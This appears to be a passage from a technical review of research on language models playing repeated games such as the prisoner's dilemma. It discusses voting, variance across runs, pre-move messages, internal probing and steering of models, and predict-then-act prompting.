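In Mehta's document-search experiments, four models each attempted 200 questions ten times, and the vote covered only final answers. Voting over three attempts raised accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. Voting over ten raised it by 4.4 points for Llama 3.1 70B, the model that gained most, and slightly lowered it for Gemini 3 Pro.

Using the same three attempts as a filter worked better. When a model answered only if all three agreed, its accuracy on the questions it answered rose by 6 to 14 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Llama, to between 87% and 88%, but by only about 1 point for Gemini. The three models with larger gains left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered. Llama correctly answered about 47% of all the questions this way, compared with 74% when it answered every question once. Part of the gain came from skipping hard questions.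 Once Mehta controlled for difficulty, the link between consistent behavior and accuracy weakened, and for Claude it disappeared.

Voting gains little here because separate attempts often share an early mistake. If 70% of attempts at some question end in the same wrong answer, a vote of three is wrong 78% of the time. Consistency is no protection. On the 36 hardest questions, there were 61 cases in which a model took no more than two different routes in ten attempts, and Mehta's automatic grading marked the majority answer wrong in 52 of them. (About 30% of those 52 were correct answers in different words.)

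A game player using SC votes at every step instead of once over complete attempts, which helps correct occasional mistakes. Suppose a task has five steps and each goes wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. A single attempt gets all five right 59% of the time. Voting over three complete attempts raises this to 63% if the failed attempts all give the same wrong answer, while a vote of three at every step raises it to 87%.

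The filter has no direct equivalent in a matrix game because a player must move in every round. An experimenter could have the player fall back on a fixed rule such as tit-for-tat when its samples disagree, but this would make no sense in matching pennies, where a good player's samples should disagree.

Mehta's results also show that the temperature setting is a poor guide to how much a model varies. At temperature 0, Llama still took an average of 2.3 different routes per question over five attempts, and GPT-5 took 1.4. At 0.7, by contrast, more than 99% of Gemini's runs followed identical routes until Mehta changed a second sampling setting. Researchers who find no variation between runs of a game experiment should therefore check that the software was sampling.

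### Variance across runs, rounds and languages

Studies of games often report three measures of variability from *FAIRGAME* (2025), a software framework for games between language models. Proverbio, Buscemi and colleagues (2025) used them in *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* for a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in five languages, with ten repeats of each setting. "Internal variability" is the variance of results when the same model plays the same scenario again. "Cross-language inconsistency" compares the average result in each language. "Variability over rounds" is the variance within one game, averaged over games.

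To see how different these are, suppose a model plays a four-round prisoner's dilemma twice in English and twice in French, and each cooperative move (J) counts as 1 and each defection (F) as 0.

| Moves | Variance between runs in one language | Variance between languages | Variance between rounds of a run | Variance of all 16 moves together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In each language, one run of JJJJ and one of FFFF | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
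| JFJF in every run | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| JJJJ in both English runs, FFFF in both French runs | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

Only the first of these columns shows run-to-run variance. The last column shows the variance of "the whole results set", which Proverbio and colleagues use in their formula for internal variability. Applied literally, the formula gives the same value in all three cases, although they describe the measure as variance between repeats. They also divide each measure by a maximum value, so a score of 1 can come from either a large or a small underlying spread.

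Their scores are still useful for ranking models on one measure at a time. In a one-round zero-sum game, GPT-4o had the lowest internal variability of four models (0.79) but the highest cross-language inconsistency (1.00). In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it had the lowest cross-language inconsistency (0.37). A model that is steady on one measure or in one game may be unsteady on another. Temperature does not explain the differences well, since Mistral Large varied strongly from round to round at a temperature of only 0.3.

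Differences in play between languages can come from errors in the prompts. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, used *FAIRGAME*'s prompts in 10,000 ten-round games with five newer models. They found that the Arabic and Chinese versions describe the payoffs as penalties but then tell the player to maximize its reward. This mistake may explain some of the inconsistency in studies that use these prompts.

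Han and colleagues mainly wanted to test how multiplying every payoff by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000, affects play. This scaling leaves the strategic problem unchanged, but it substantially changed how often the models cooperated, often in opposite directions for different models. Averaging over models would have hidden much of the effect.

The format of a persona can matter even more. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of moves when the prompt gave their persona in a plain format, and in 23.0% when it gave a matching persona in a descriptive format. When GPT-5.2 played against four simple programs, the same change shifted its cooperation rate by an average of 27 points, compared with 75 in self-play. In self-play, both players receive the changed persona, and each reacts to the other's changed behavior. Two of the other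 three models also showed a larger effect in self-play, while DeepSeek V3.2 showed a smaller one. A majority vote over samples of one prompt cannot remove such differences, because every sample comes from the same wording.

The same experiment gives a rough estimate of run-to-run variance. The 95% confidence interval for the 75-point drop, based on 30 pairs of runs, is 62.0 to 88.3 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 35 points across pairs. Players with the plain persona nearly always cooperated, so most of that variation must come from runs with the descriptive persona. Those runs had an average cooperation rate of 23%, which limits their standard deviation to 42 points, the value if every run were either fully cooperative or fully uncooperative. The estimated 35 points is close to that maximum, so the runs probably differed a great deal.

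Too few studies directly measure how much play varies between samples or runs. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), for example, compares models with people who played against the same partner or changing partners, but leaves replication across independent runs to future work.

### Messages as another way to steady play

Two studies from 2026 made play steadier by letting the players exchange a short message before each move. Economists call such messages "cheap talk" because they don't affect payoffs or bind the sender. Both studies used self-play with the same four small open-weight models: Gemma 2 9B, Granite 3.3 8B, Falcon 3 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The games lasted ten rounds, though the players were not told this, and the prompts described them in six ways, for example as a business or an international-relations problem. Each combination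 of model, description and game had 100 runs with messages and 100 without, mostly at temperature 0.8.

Lorè and Heydari (2026), in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, calculated the average cooperation rate of all players in each round of a prisoner's dilemma. They then drew a smooth curve through the ten averages and measured how far the averages typically lay from it. Messages significantly reduced this distance in 17 of 24 combinations of model and game description. For Qwen in the business version, it fell from 0.41 to less than 0.01, whereas Falcon's largest reduction was 0.05. With reworded prompts, messages still significantly reduced the distance in 15 combinations for one new wording and 12 for another.

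In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) added the stag hunt and two other games and counted how often a player changed its move from one round to the next. Over 19,200 runs, messages cut this switching rate from 63.8% to 18.9%. The rate fell significantly in 71 of 96 combinations and rose significantly in five, all of which described the game as a social or team situation. Most of the average effect came from Qwen and Granite, whose switching rates fell by 83.2 and 73.5 percentage points. The rate fell by only 14.5 points for Gemma and 8.3 for Falcon.

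Much of the switching that messages removed was not random. A player who cooperates at random with a fixed probability *p* switches with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most one half. Without messages, Qwen switched 94.4% of the time, and 91.5% of its players changed their move after every round. They did so even in Harmony, a game where cooperating earns more whatever the other player does.

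Messages also raised the average cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma from 58.6% to 82.1%, and each player's average score from 2.34 to 2.74 points a round. Full cooperation would earn each player 3 points a round.

These results concern steadiness within a run, and Lorè and colleagues distinguish their measure from reliability across runs. If half of all runs were fully cooperative and the other half fully uncooperative, no player would ever switch and the average cooperation rate would stay at 50%. Both studies' measures would then be zero, although run-to-run variance would be as high as possible. Conversely, when Lorè and Heydari set the temperature to 0, repeated runs were nearly identical, yet Qwen and Granite without messages scored 0.52 on the instability measure in 11 of 12 cases, which is about the score expected if all players alternate in step.

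Messages may even make runs differ more. Without them, 80.3% of Qwen's players in the prisoner's dilemma switched after every round and so cooperated in exactly five of the ten rounds. With messages, Qwen's average cooperation rate was 90.5% and its players seldom switched. If every player had kept to one action throughout, their cooperation rates would have had a standard deviation of 29 percentage points.

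### Messages compared with voting

Voting strengthens whatever tendency a model already has, so a model that habitually alternates would switch even more often. If Qwen had a 94.4% chance of switching at every decision, a vote of five samples would raise that to 99.8%. Messages change what the model reads before it chooses, and they lowered Qwen's actual switching rate to about 11%.

Voting could reduce switching more in a model that usually repeats its move. Gemma switched 16.7% of the time in the stag hunt without messages and 11.5% with them. If every decision had the same 16.7% chance of being a switch, a majority vote over five samples would cut the rate to 3.6%. This is a best case, because a few players who always alternate could produce the same average, and voting would not change their moves.

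A formula that Lorè and colleagues use makes the comparison more precise. Let *p* be the probability that a player cooperates in one round and *q* the probability that it cooperates in the next. If the two choices are independent draws, the probability that the moves differ is

(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term measures how much the player's preference changes between the rounds, and the other two measure the randomness of each choice. Voting reduces the randomness unless *p* and *q* are each 0, 1 or one half, but it can increase the change in preference. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, a vote of five lowers the chance of a switch from 26% to 7%. If they are 0.6 and 0.4, on either side of one half, the same vote raises the chance from 52% to 57%.

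Lorè and colleagues used records of finished games to recalculate Qwen's choices with and without the partner's latest message. The message lowered the expected switching rate by 12.9 percentage points, 8.7 from less randomness and 4.2 from smaller changes in preference. Some of this drop had little to do with communication, since a few unrelated statements, such as that grass is green, lowered the rate by 7.4 points. But when the prompt presented the same statements as a message from the partner, the rate rose by 8.2 points.

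Messaging also takes fewer model calls than voting. It adds one call per player per round, so a 16-round game takes 64 calls, compared with 96 when both players use a vote of three. But messaging requires an opponent who can send and read messages, and it adds communication to the game, whereas a player can use voting without the opponent's help or knowledge.

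## Repeated runs and internal measurements of open-weight models

Researchers can run open-weight models many times at low cost and measure what happens inside them as they choose. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos did both in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*. They had four models, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, play 50-round games against copies of themselves at temperature 0.7. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training. They ran each setting 15 times with Llama-3-8B and 10 times with each of the other models.

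The prompts differed only in their last line. Direct prompting asked for one word, the name of an action. CoT told the model to think step by step first. A "scratchpad" version told the model that it could reason without its opponent seeing the reasoning. Under all the prompts, the game record contained only past moves, so neither player saw the other's reasoning. The scratchpad prompt therefore differed from CoT only in making the reasoning optional and mentioning that it was private.

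### Distance from equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos compare how often the players chose each action over a whole game with the nearest Nash equilibrium of a single round. In the prisoner's dilemma, that equilibrium is mutual defection. If the two players cooperate in shares *a* and *b* of the rounds, the distance is

√(2*a*² + 2*b*²).

The distance is 0 if both players always defect and 2 if both always cooperate. When both cooperate equally often, it is twice their cooperation rate. The table gives the average distance and the standard deviation across runs.

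| Model | Direct | CoT | Scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.04 ± 0.01 | 0.04 ± 0.05 | 0.43 ± 0.10 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.01 | 0.93 ± 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.00 ± 0.00 | 0.44 ± 0.75 | 0.84 ± 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.00 ± 0.00 | 0.29 ± 0.29 | 1.34 ± 0.54 |

With direct prompting, the three larger models cooperated in every round of every run, while Llama-3-8B almost always defected. The same split appeared at temperature 0. However, the larger models' cooperation collapsed when they played against Llama-3-8B.

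CoT ended most of the larger models' cooperation, which brought them closer to equilibrium but lowered their scores. Each player earned 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector earned 5 and the cooperator 0. Two copies of Llama-3-70B therefore earned 150 points each with direct prompting but only about 50 each with CoT. For the other two models, the distances from equilibrium give only a range of possible scores. Qwen2.5-32B's average must have fallen to between 72 and 83 points, and Qwen2.5-72B's to between 64 and 72.

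CoT also made some results much less repeatable. Qwen2.5-32B's ten distances with CoT average 0.44 and have a standard deviation of 0.75, close to the maximum of about 0.83 possible for that average. Its runs must have split into two groups, probably about eight with nearly constant defection and two with nearly constant cooperation. The scratchpad results for the same model suggest a split of about six to four. Even with ten runs, the standard error of the CoT average is 0.24, more than half the average.

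Lekeas and Stamatopoulos did not test SC. With direct prompting, its majority vote would probably have changed nothing for the larger models, since they never defected. With CoT, voting might have made Qwen2.5-32B's individual moves steadier without making its runs more alike.

### Coordination games and matching pennies

In the other games, CoT mostly moved play away from equilibrium.

| Game | Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
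|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | Direct | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| | CoT | 0.29 ± 0.22 | 0.07 ± 0.05 | 0.05 ± 0.04 | 0.21 ± 0.28 |
| Battle of the sexes | Direct | 0.03 ± 0.03 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.30 ± 0.13 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| | CoT | 0.39 ± 0.14 | 0.14 ± 0.13 | 0.03 ± 0.03 | 0.07 ± 0.06 |
| Matching pennies | Direct | 0.43 ± 0.14 | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.00 ± 0.01 | 0.06 ± 0.04 |
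| | CoT | 0.34 ± 0.12 | 0.25 ± 0.15 | 0.25 ± 0.24 | 0.59 ± 0.28 |

With the prisoner's dilemma included, the standard deviation between runs was higher with CoT than with direct prompting in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and game. The exceptions were Qwen2.5-32B in battle of the sexes and Llama-3-8B in matching pennies.

In the stag hunt, all four models hunted stag in nearly every round when prompted directly. Both players hunting stag is an equilibrium and the highest-scoring outcome. With CoT, the models sometimes hunted hare. In this version, two stag hunters earn 4 points each, a hare hunter always earns 3 and a lone stag hunter earns nothing. Hunting stag therefore scores at least as well on average as hunting hare only if the other player is at least 75% likely to hunt stag, so a model that reasons about risk has some grounds for choosing hare.

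In battle of the sexes, directly prompted pairs usually settled on the opera, player A's favorite, which earned A 2 points a round and B 1. The prompt also listed the opera first, which may have made them more likely to choose it. With CoT, player B chose its own favorite more often, and both players earned nothing in rounds when their choices differed.

With Qwen2.5-32B, by contrast, CoT reduced the distance from 0.30 under direct prompting to 0.03. It is unclear how many points this gained. At temperature 0, the two directly prompted copies alternated between the venues out of step, so they chose different venues in all 50 rounds and scored zero. Their distance was only 0.33, because each player's even split between venues is close to the mixed equilibrium. Two players alternating in step would have had the same distance but earned 1.5 points each per round. The paper describes the same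 model's play at temperature 0.7 as partly miscoordinated in one place and as coordinated in another. CoT raised the copies' joint score a great deal if they had been choosing different venues, but hardly at all if they had been alternating in step.

The measure has the same weakness in matching pennies. At temperature 0, the two copies of Llama-3-70B alternated in step, and player A won all 50 rounds. Each player chose heads half the time, so the distance was zero, although player B could have won every round by breaking the pattern. With CoT, the larger models favored one side more strongly. Qwen2.5-72B's distance of 0.59 is what would result if each player chose one side about 80% of the time. The stronger bias fits Foster's finding that reasoning makes choices less random, but it does not show that the directly prompted players were harder to exploit.

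### Reading the model's leaning layer by layer

A language model processes a prompt through a stack of layers. Llama-3-8B has 32. Each layer updates a vector, or long list of numbers, for every token. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for each possible next token. The logit lens applies this conversion after each earlier layer too, which roughly shows how the scores shift towards one answer.

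Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used 50 prisoner's dilemma prompts in which both players had defected in all of the previous 5 to 24 rounds. At each layer, they compared the probabilities of the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" and ignored all other tokens. In Llama-3-8B, the first 24 layers favored "Defect". The balance then shifted sharply toward "Cooperate", which had 95.2% of the two words' combined probability by the second-to-last layer. The last layer reduced this to 39.3%, so the final output favored defection.

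The larger models showed the same late shift towards cooperation but a smaller final correction. "Cooperate" finished at 82.1% in Llama-3-70B and 58.9% in Qwen2.5-72B. A version of Llama-3-8B trained to predict text but not to follow instructions reached about 99%, with no correction. This suggests that the cooperative leaning comes from the original training text and that later training reduced it in the small model.

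These measurements fit the models' behavior with direct prompting, since the model that finishes below 50% defects and the two that finish above 50% cooperate. The paper also argues that the size of the final correction matches the order of the models' behavior with CoT, but its results contradict this. Llama-3-70B had the strongest final leaning towards cooperation but cooperated least when prompted with CoT. The paper treats Llama-3-70B's CoT distance of 0.00 as full cooperation, although 0 means constant defection.

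The mismatch is unsurprising because the lens was applied at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. If Llama-3-70B leans towards cooperation at that point and then defects, its written reasoning probably reverses the leaning. That would explain why CoT changes the move. But the lens was not applied during the reasoning, so it cannot show which step causes the reversal, or whether the leaning towards cooperation weakens or is outweighed.

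The readings are also an imperfect guide to actual play. The prompts left out the chat formatting used in the games. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos let Llama-3-8B continue from them, it wrote "Please respond with your answer" instead of naming an action, so the lens was comparing two words that the model would not have written next. An earlier set of prompts had put Llama-3-70B's final leaning towards cooperation at 45.2%, below one half instead of above it. With the later prompts, the model still leaned towards cooperation after many rounds of mutual defection, but in actual games its cooperation collapsed against a partner that defected.

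### Steering the choice from inside

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos changed Llama-3-8B's internal vectors directly to test whether they could control the leaning. They averaged the vectors for each of two contrasting sets of prompts and used the difference as a "cooperative direction". Adding a small negative multiple of this direction raised the probability of defection from about 61% to 99.5%. A positive multiple raised cooperation to 82%, although the model's text began to break down.

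A more precise version set the vector's component in the cooperative direction to a chosen value, at only one layer and one token. As that value increased, the probability of cooperation rose steadily from almost zero to 93%, and the text stayed readable.

The effect does not come from a few easily identified parts of the model. Attention heads are components that draw information from earlier tokens. Switching off the five heads that focused most on the opponent's moves changed the probability of cooperation by only 4 percentage points, compared with 22 points for switching off all 32 heads in one layer.

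It is less clear that the direction represents cooperation. When the researchers calculated three new directions from fresh prompts, they were nearly identical to each other but almost at right angles to the original. Fixing their values at the high setting gave cooperation rates of 8% to 51%, compared with 93% for the original direction. Some random directions also had large effects. Fixing one at the low setting raised cooperation from 39% to 86%. Only the original direction gave strong control both ways, but a large change in the choice is not by itself evidence that a direction has a particular meaning.

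The steering test also used the one model that defects without any reasoning, and measured that model's choice before it wrote anything. The test shows that changing the internal vectors can cause cooperation or defection. No one has tested whether CoT ends cooperation in the larger models by changing the same part of the vector.

### Action names and stated equilibria

The larger models' constant cooperation depended on the action names "Cooperate" and "Defect". It persisted when Lekeas and Stamatopoulos removed the game's name or rescaled the payoffs, but disappeared when they gave the actions neutral names. The late internal shift towards cooperation also disappeared under the neutral names.

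They then generated 48 games with random payoffs, calling each one a "Two-Player Decision Task" and naming the actions Circle and Square. Six of the games were social dilemmas, in which each player has a dominant action but both would do better if both chose the other. Over three runs of each dilemma at temperature 0.7, the three larger models' average distances ranged from 0.08 to 1.12, compared with 2.00 in the named prisoner's dilemma.

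The paper concludes that no model settled into constant cooperation in any of these dilemmas, but its tables include cases that came close. In one dilemma, two copies of Llama-3-8B reached the mutually better outcome about 96% of the time. In another, Qwen2.5-72B reached it about 98% of the time at temperature 0, though not in the sampled runs. These results could reflect a preference for one of the labels rather than cooperation, especially in Llama-3-8B, which defects in the named game.

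Even with neutral names, the models often failed to play near an equilibrium. Across all 48 games, Qwen2.5-72B came within 0.1 of an equilibrium in 42%, Qwen2.5-32B in 17%, Llama-3-8B in 8% and Llama-3-70B in none. This weakens the paper's claim that models miss equilibrium play because they react to particular words rather than because they lack ability. The words may explain the constant cooperation in one game, but the models also play many unfamiliar games poorly without them.

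Presentation also affected models' choices in other experiments. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) gave models 490 one-round prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs and no story, and the vast majority of the models chose the equilibrium. Adding explicit payoffs to realistic stories raised the share of equilibrium choices in the prisoner's dilemma and a similar game by an average of 7.7 percentage points across 14 models.

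Experimenters can limit the influence of action names by varying them. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) draws one of six pairs of neutral letters for each game and randomly changes which letter means cooperation from round to round. If the names are fixed and meaningful, part of CoT's apparent effect may be a change in how the model reacts to the word "Cooperate".

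A second problem with the prompts is that the prisoner's dilemma description states the equilibrium: "Nash: both defect, but mutual cooperation is Pareto optimal". (An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other.) Removing the statement of the equilibrium made no difference to the results, but Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tried this only with direct prompting. A model that reasons first can build an argument on the statement, which a model that must answer in one word has little chance to do. The instructions also call the player a "rational agent" whose goal is to maximize its own payoff, which makes the textbook argument for defection even easier to make.

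The descriptions of stag hunt and battle of the sexes do not name an equilibrium, and in those games CoT usually moved play away from equilibrium. This is consistent with the stated equilibrium partly explaining the prisoner's dilemma result. Matching pennies is a partial counterexample, since its description gives the 50–50 equilibrium and CoT still moved the three larger models away from it, but stating the equilibrium is not enough to make a model choose randomly.

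### Two different results for Llama models

Georgousis and colleagues found no such collapse with a later model, Llama 3.3 70B. Against copies of itself, it scored 64 points, the total for constant cooperation, with every type of prompt, including CoT. Chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because neither study found much variation between runs. The experiments differ in several other ways.

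| | Lekeas and Stamatopoulos | Georgousis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3-70B | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Rounds per game | 50 | 16 |
| Runs per setting | 10 | 5, or 2 with SC |
| Payoffs (lone defector, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, lone cooperator) | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 6, 4, 2, 1 |
| Position of the CoT instruction | last line of each request | system prompt, which sets general instructions |

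Every payoff in the second experiment is one point higher than in the first, so a player gains or loses the same amount by changing its action, and the strategic problem is the same. Models may still react to the numbers themselves, as Han and colleagues found when they multiplied payoffs. Both experiments used a temperature of 0.7 and prompts that told players to maximize their own points.

The amount of reasoning is a more promising explanation. An instruction at the end of every request is harder to overlook than one in the system prompt, and if the 50-token limit that Georgousis and colleagues report covered the reasoning, their players could write only a few sentences. The sentence about the equilibrium in the other experiment could also have made the reasoning favour defection, or the two versions of Llama may behave differently. Running both models with both sets of prompts would help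 distinguish between these explanations.

### Information that does not reach the move

CoT might help in a different way if models already hold useful information about their opponent but fail to act on it. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested whether this happens in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played repeated 2×2 games with random payoffs against opponents who chose between actions A and B with fixed probabilities. The models were instructed to reply with only a letter.

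The researchers trained a simple statistical model, called a probe, to estimate the opponent's probabilities from the player's internal vectors. Its estimates were more accurate than those the models gave when asked. If the models had chosen the best reply to the probe's estimates, they would have earned more in about 95% of games. Llama 3.1 70B's actual play achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over choosing at random. Part of the shortfall came from favoring one action letter over the other.

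The probe may not have found anything very sophisticated for this quantity. A similar statistical model that used only the game record did almost as well, because the opponent's strategy is close to a count of its past moves. Either way, the models had the information available and used it poorly.

Changing the internal vectors to suggest a different opponent moved the models' choices in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. Writing the probe's estimate into the prompt affected the choices much more but did not reliably increase the payoffs. CoT may therefore lead a model to use information it would otherwise neglect, but stating that information does not guarantee a better move.

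Long games may add to the difficulty. In round 15, a probe could recover the opponent's first and most recent moves most easily from Llama 3.1 70B's vectors, and the middle moves least easily. The models' internal estimates of their opponent's type also responded less appropriately to new moves as the game went on.

### How written reasoning changes a choice

In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) followed a model's internal representations while it reasoned, a stage that the logit-lens readings of Llama and Qwen did not cover. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B played 250 prisoner's dilemma games of 30 rounds, 50 against each of five programs. The payoffs were again 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt showed the last ten rounds and gave a 70% chance that the game would continue after each round.

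The researchers paused the model's reasoning after every sentence and asked two multiple-choice questions about what kind of opponent it faced and what it would do. They recorded the probability of each answer. The model's answer about its opponent usually settled first, and changes in that answer tended to come before changes in the intended move. The answer about the opponent settled after a median of 29% of the reasoning against an opponent that always defected, and 88% against tit-for-tat. The intended move typically settled after 98%.

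The table compares the answers before any reasoning with those after all of it.

| Opponent | Correctly identified, before → after | Probability of the best move, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% → 88% | 27% → 83% |
| Always defects | 91% → 96% | 34% → 94% |
| Random | 0% → 26% | 32% → 87% |
| Grim | 10% → 21% | 41% → 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% → 51% | 71% → 35% |

Reasoning seems to help against four opponents and do harm against one. It raised the probability of defection from around 30% to at least 65% against both the first three opponents in the table and tit-for-tat. Defecting is always the best move against those three, while cooperating is best against tit-for-tat. The model improved against the random player despite identifying it only about a quarter of the time, because defecting is the right choice there even for a player that doesn't know whom it faces.

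The result against grim is less impressive than it looks. The best move is to cooperate until the first defection and to defect from then on, so a model that breaks cooperation early can still score well on this measure for most of the game, even though it caused the permanent punishment it is responding to.

In 94.6% of the rounds against tit-for-tat where the model settled on the wrong opponent, it had identified tit-for-tat correctly earlier in the same reasoning. As the game went on, it increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a program that always defects. After ten rounds of mutual defection, the two look identical in the record that the model sees, so the mistake is partly due to a lack of evidence rather than a failure of reasoning. It still lowers the model's expected score. With these payoffs and a 70% chance of continuing, a player who returns to cooperation with tit-for-tat after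 mutual defection can expect 7 points over the rest of the game, compared with 3.3 for one who keeps defecting.

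## Asking the model to predict its opponent before it moves

Predict-then-act prompting asks the model what the other player will do next, and only then asks for a move. This is more specific than a general instruction to think step by step, which doesn't tell the model what to think about. Akata and colleagues tried it in their 2023 preprint after noticing that GPT-4 played battle of the sexes oddly, and they later named it "social chain-of-thought".

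### GPT-4 and a partner who takes turns

In their version of the game, two players who choose the same option earn 10 and 7 points, with the 10 going to the player who prefers that option. GPT-4 played ten rounds against the program that alternated between the options, starting with GPT-4's favorite. GPT-4 chose its favorite every time, so the two coordinated in only five rounds and GPT-4 earned 50 points. It would have earned 85 by alternating in step with the program. Changing the option labels, their order or the currency made no difference. When the researchers gradually altered the payoffs so that GPT-4 preferred the other option, it stuck to that one instead.

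GPT-4 had detected the pattern, however. When the researchers asked it to predict its partner's next move, it was right from round 5 onwards. When they presented the same moves as a game between two other players, it was right from round 3.

They then had GPT-4 make its prediction before each move, and it began to alternate. In the version of the study published in 2025, Akata and colleagues report that coordination with the alternating program rose from 50% to 80% of rounds. GPT-4 chose its favorite in seven rounds. These figures fit a game in which it matched its partner in every round from the fifth onwards, which would earn GPT-4 71 points and raise its partner's score from 35 to 65. (The preprint dates the alternation from round 6 and the published version from round 5. Both can describe the same game, because round 5 was the turn for GPT-4's favorite anyway.)

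A player that predicts its opponent can coordinate more often and still score poorly. When a predicting GPT-4 played first against an ordinary one, they coordinated in nine of ten rounds, but the predicting copy chose its own favorite only once, so it earned 63 to 66 points and its partner earned 87 to 90. Two predicting copies coordinated in every round, compared with 60% of rounds for two ordinary copies, but always on player 1's favorite. Player 1 therefore earned 100 points and player 2 earned 70, whereas taking turns would have given each 85.

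These results provide little evidence about run-to-run variance. Akata and colleagues set the temperature to 0, and all the coordination rates are multiples of 10%, which is what a single ten-round game per pairing would produce. They also did not compare predict-then-act with ordinary CoT in these games, so some of the improvement might come from adding any step before the move, whether or not it involves prediction.

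### Games against people

The published version adds an experiment with 195 people recruited through the online platform Prolific. Each person played ten rounds of battle of the sexes and ten of the prisoner's dilemma, in random order, for a small bonus that depended on their points. The researchers told participants that they might face a person or a machine, but the opponent was always GPT-4. One group played both games against GPT-4 with direct prompting, and the other played against GPT-4 with predict-then-act prompting.

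| Outcome | Estimated effect of predict-then-act | 95% confidence interval | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes: participants' scores | 0.74 | 0.32 to 1.15 | 80.6 |
| Battle of the sexes: coordination | 0.33 | 0.15 to 0.51 | 13.4 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: participants' scores | 0.10 | −0.31 to 0.51 | 0.2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: both players cooperate | 0.24 | 0.05 to 0.42 | 6.5 |

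The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the data are if the prompt has an effect than if it has none. The estimates for scores and for rates are on different scales, so their sizes cannot be compared.

Coordination and mutual cooperation both increased, but the evidence for the increase in cooperation is weaker. Participants scored more points only in battle of the sexes. In this prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earns each player 8 points and mutual defection earns each 5, while a lone defector earns 10 and a lone cooperator earns 0. Extra cooperation would not raise participants' scores if it partly replaced rounds in which they had exploited GPT-4 for 10 points. The confidence interval is also consistent with a small gain in their prisoner's dilemma scores.

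Participants were also more likely to think that the predicting version was human. (The paper gives an estimate of 0.54 for this effect with an interval of 0.05 to 0.42, which cannot be right. The interval is the same as the one for joint cooperation.)

### The same method against fixed partners

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested several open-weight models against fairly predictable partners, which either alternated between moves or always played the same one. Each game lasted 100 rounds, with at least 30 games per setting. They measured regret per round, the average number of points lost compared with the best possible reply.

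The question arose from a surprising result in rock-paper-scissors. Against a partner who repeated one action for the whole game, Llama 2 70B predicted the next move correctly 96.8% of the time, yet its regret was 0.97 points a round. Choosing at random would have given a regret of 1 point. Riemer and colleagues found that models in this test chose the three actions about equally often, which is the Nash equilibrium.

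The table shows regret per round for Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, with 95% confidence intervals. The payoffs in battle of the sexes and the prisoner's dilemma are the ones Akata and colleagues used.

| Prompt | Rock-paper-scissors | Battle of the sexes | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.444 ± 0.107 | 1.391 ± 0.283 | 0.996 ± 0.133 |
| CoT | 0.213 ± 0.015 | 2.475 ± 0.208 | 0.892 ± 0.210 |
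| CoT with three worked examples | 0.121 ± 0.017 | 0.526 ± 0.081 | 2.773 ± 0.730 |
| Predict-then-act, with a written prediction | 0.256 ± 0.017 | 1.613 ± 0.163 | 0.550 ± 0.071 |
| Predict-then-act, with a prediction taken from token probabilities | 0.378 ± 0.052 | 3.437 ± 0.154 | 0.803 ± 0.097 |
| Partner's true next move stated | 0.238 ± 0.046 | 1.343 ± 0.146 | 0.839 ± 0.056 |
| True next move stated, with an instruction to maximize points | 0.153 ± 0.014 | 0.785 ± 0.072 | 0.767 ± 0.100 |
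| Simple learning program | 0.083 ± 0.004 | 0.211 ± 0.012 | 0.086 ± 0.009 |

CoT halved regret in rock-paper-scissors, increased it greatly in battle of the sexes and made no clear difference in the prisoner's dilemma. In battle of the sexes, the model loses 10 or 7 points when it fails to match its partner, depending on which option the partner repeats. These losses imply that it failed to match in about 16% of rounds with direct prompting and 29% with CoT.

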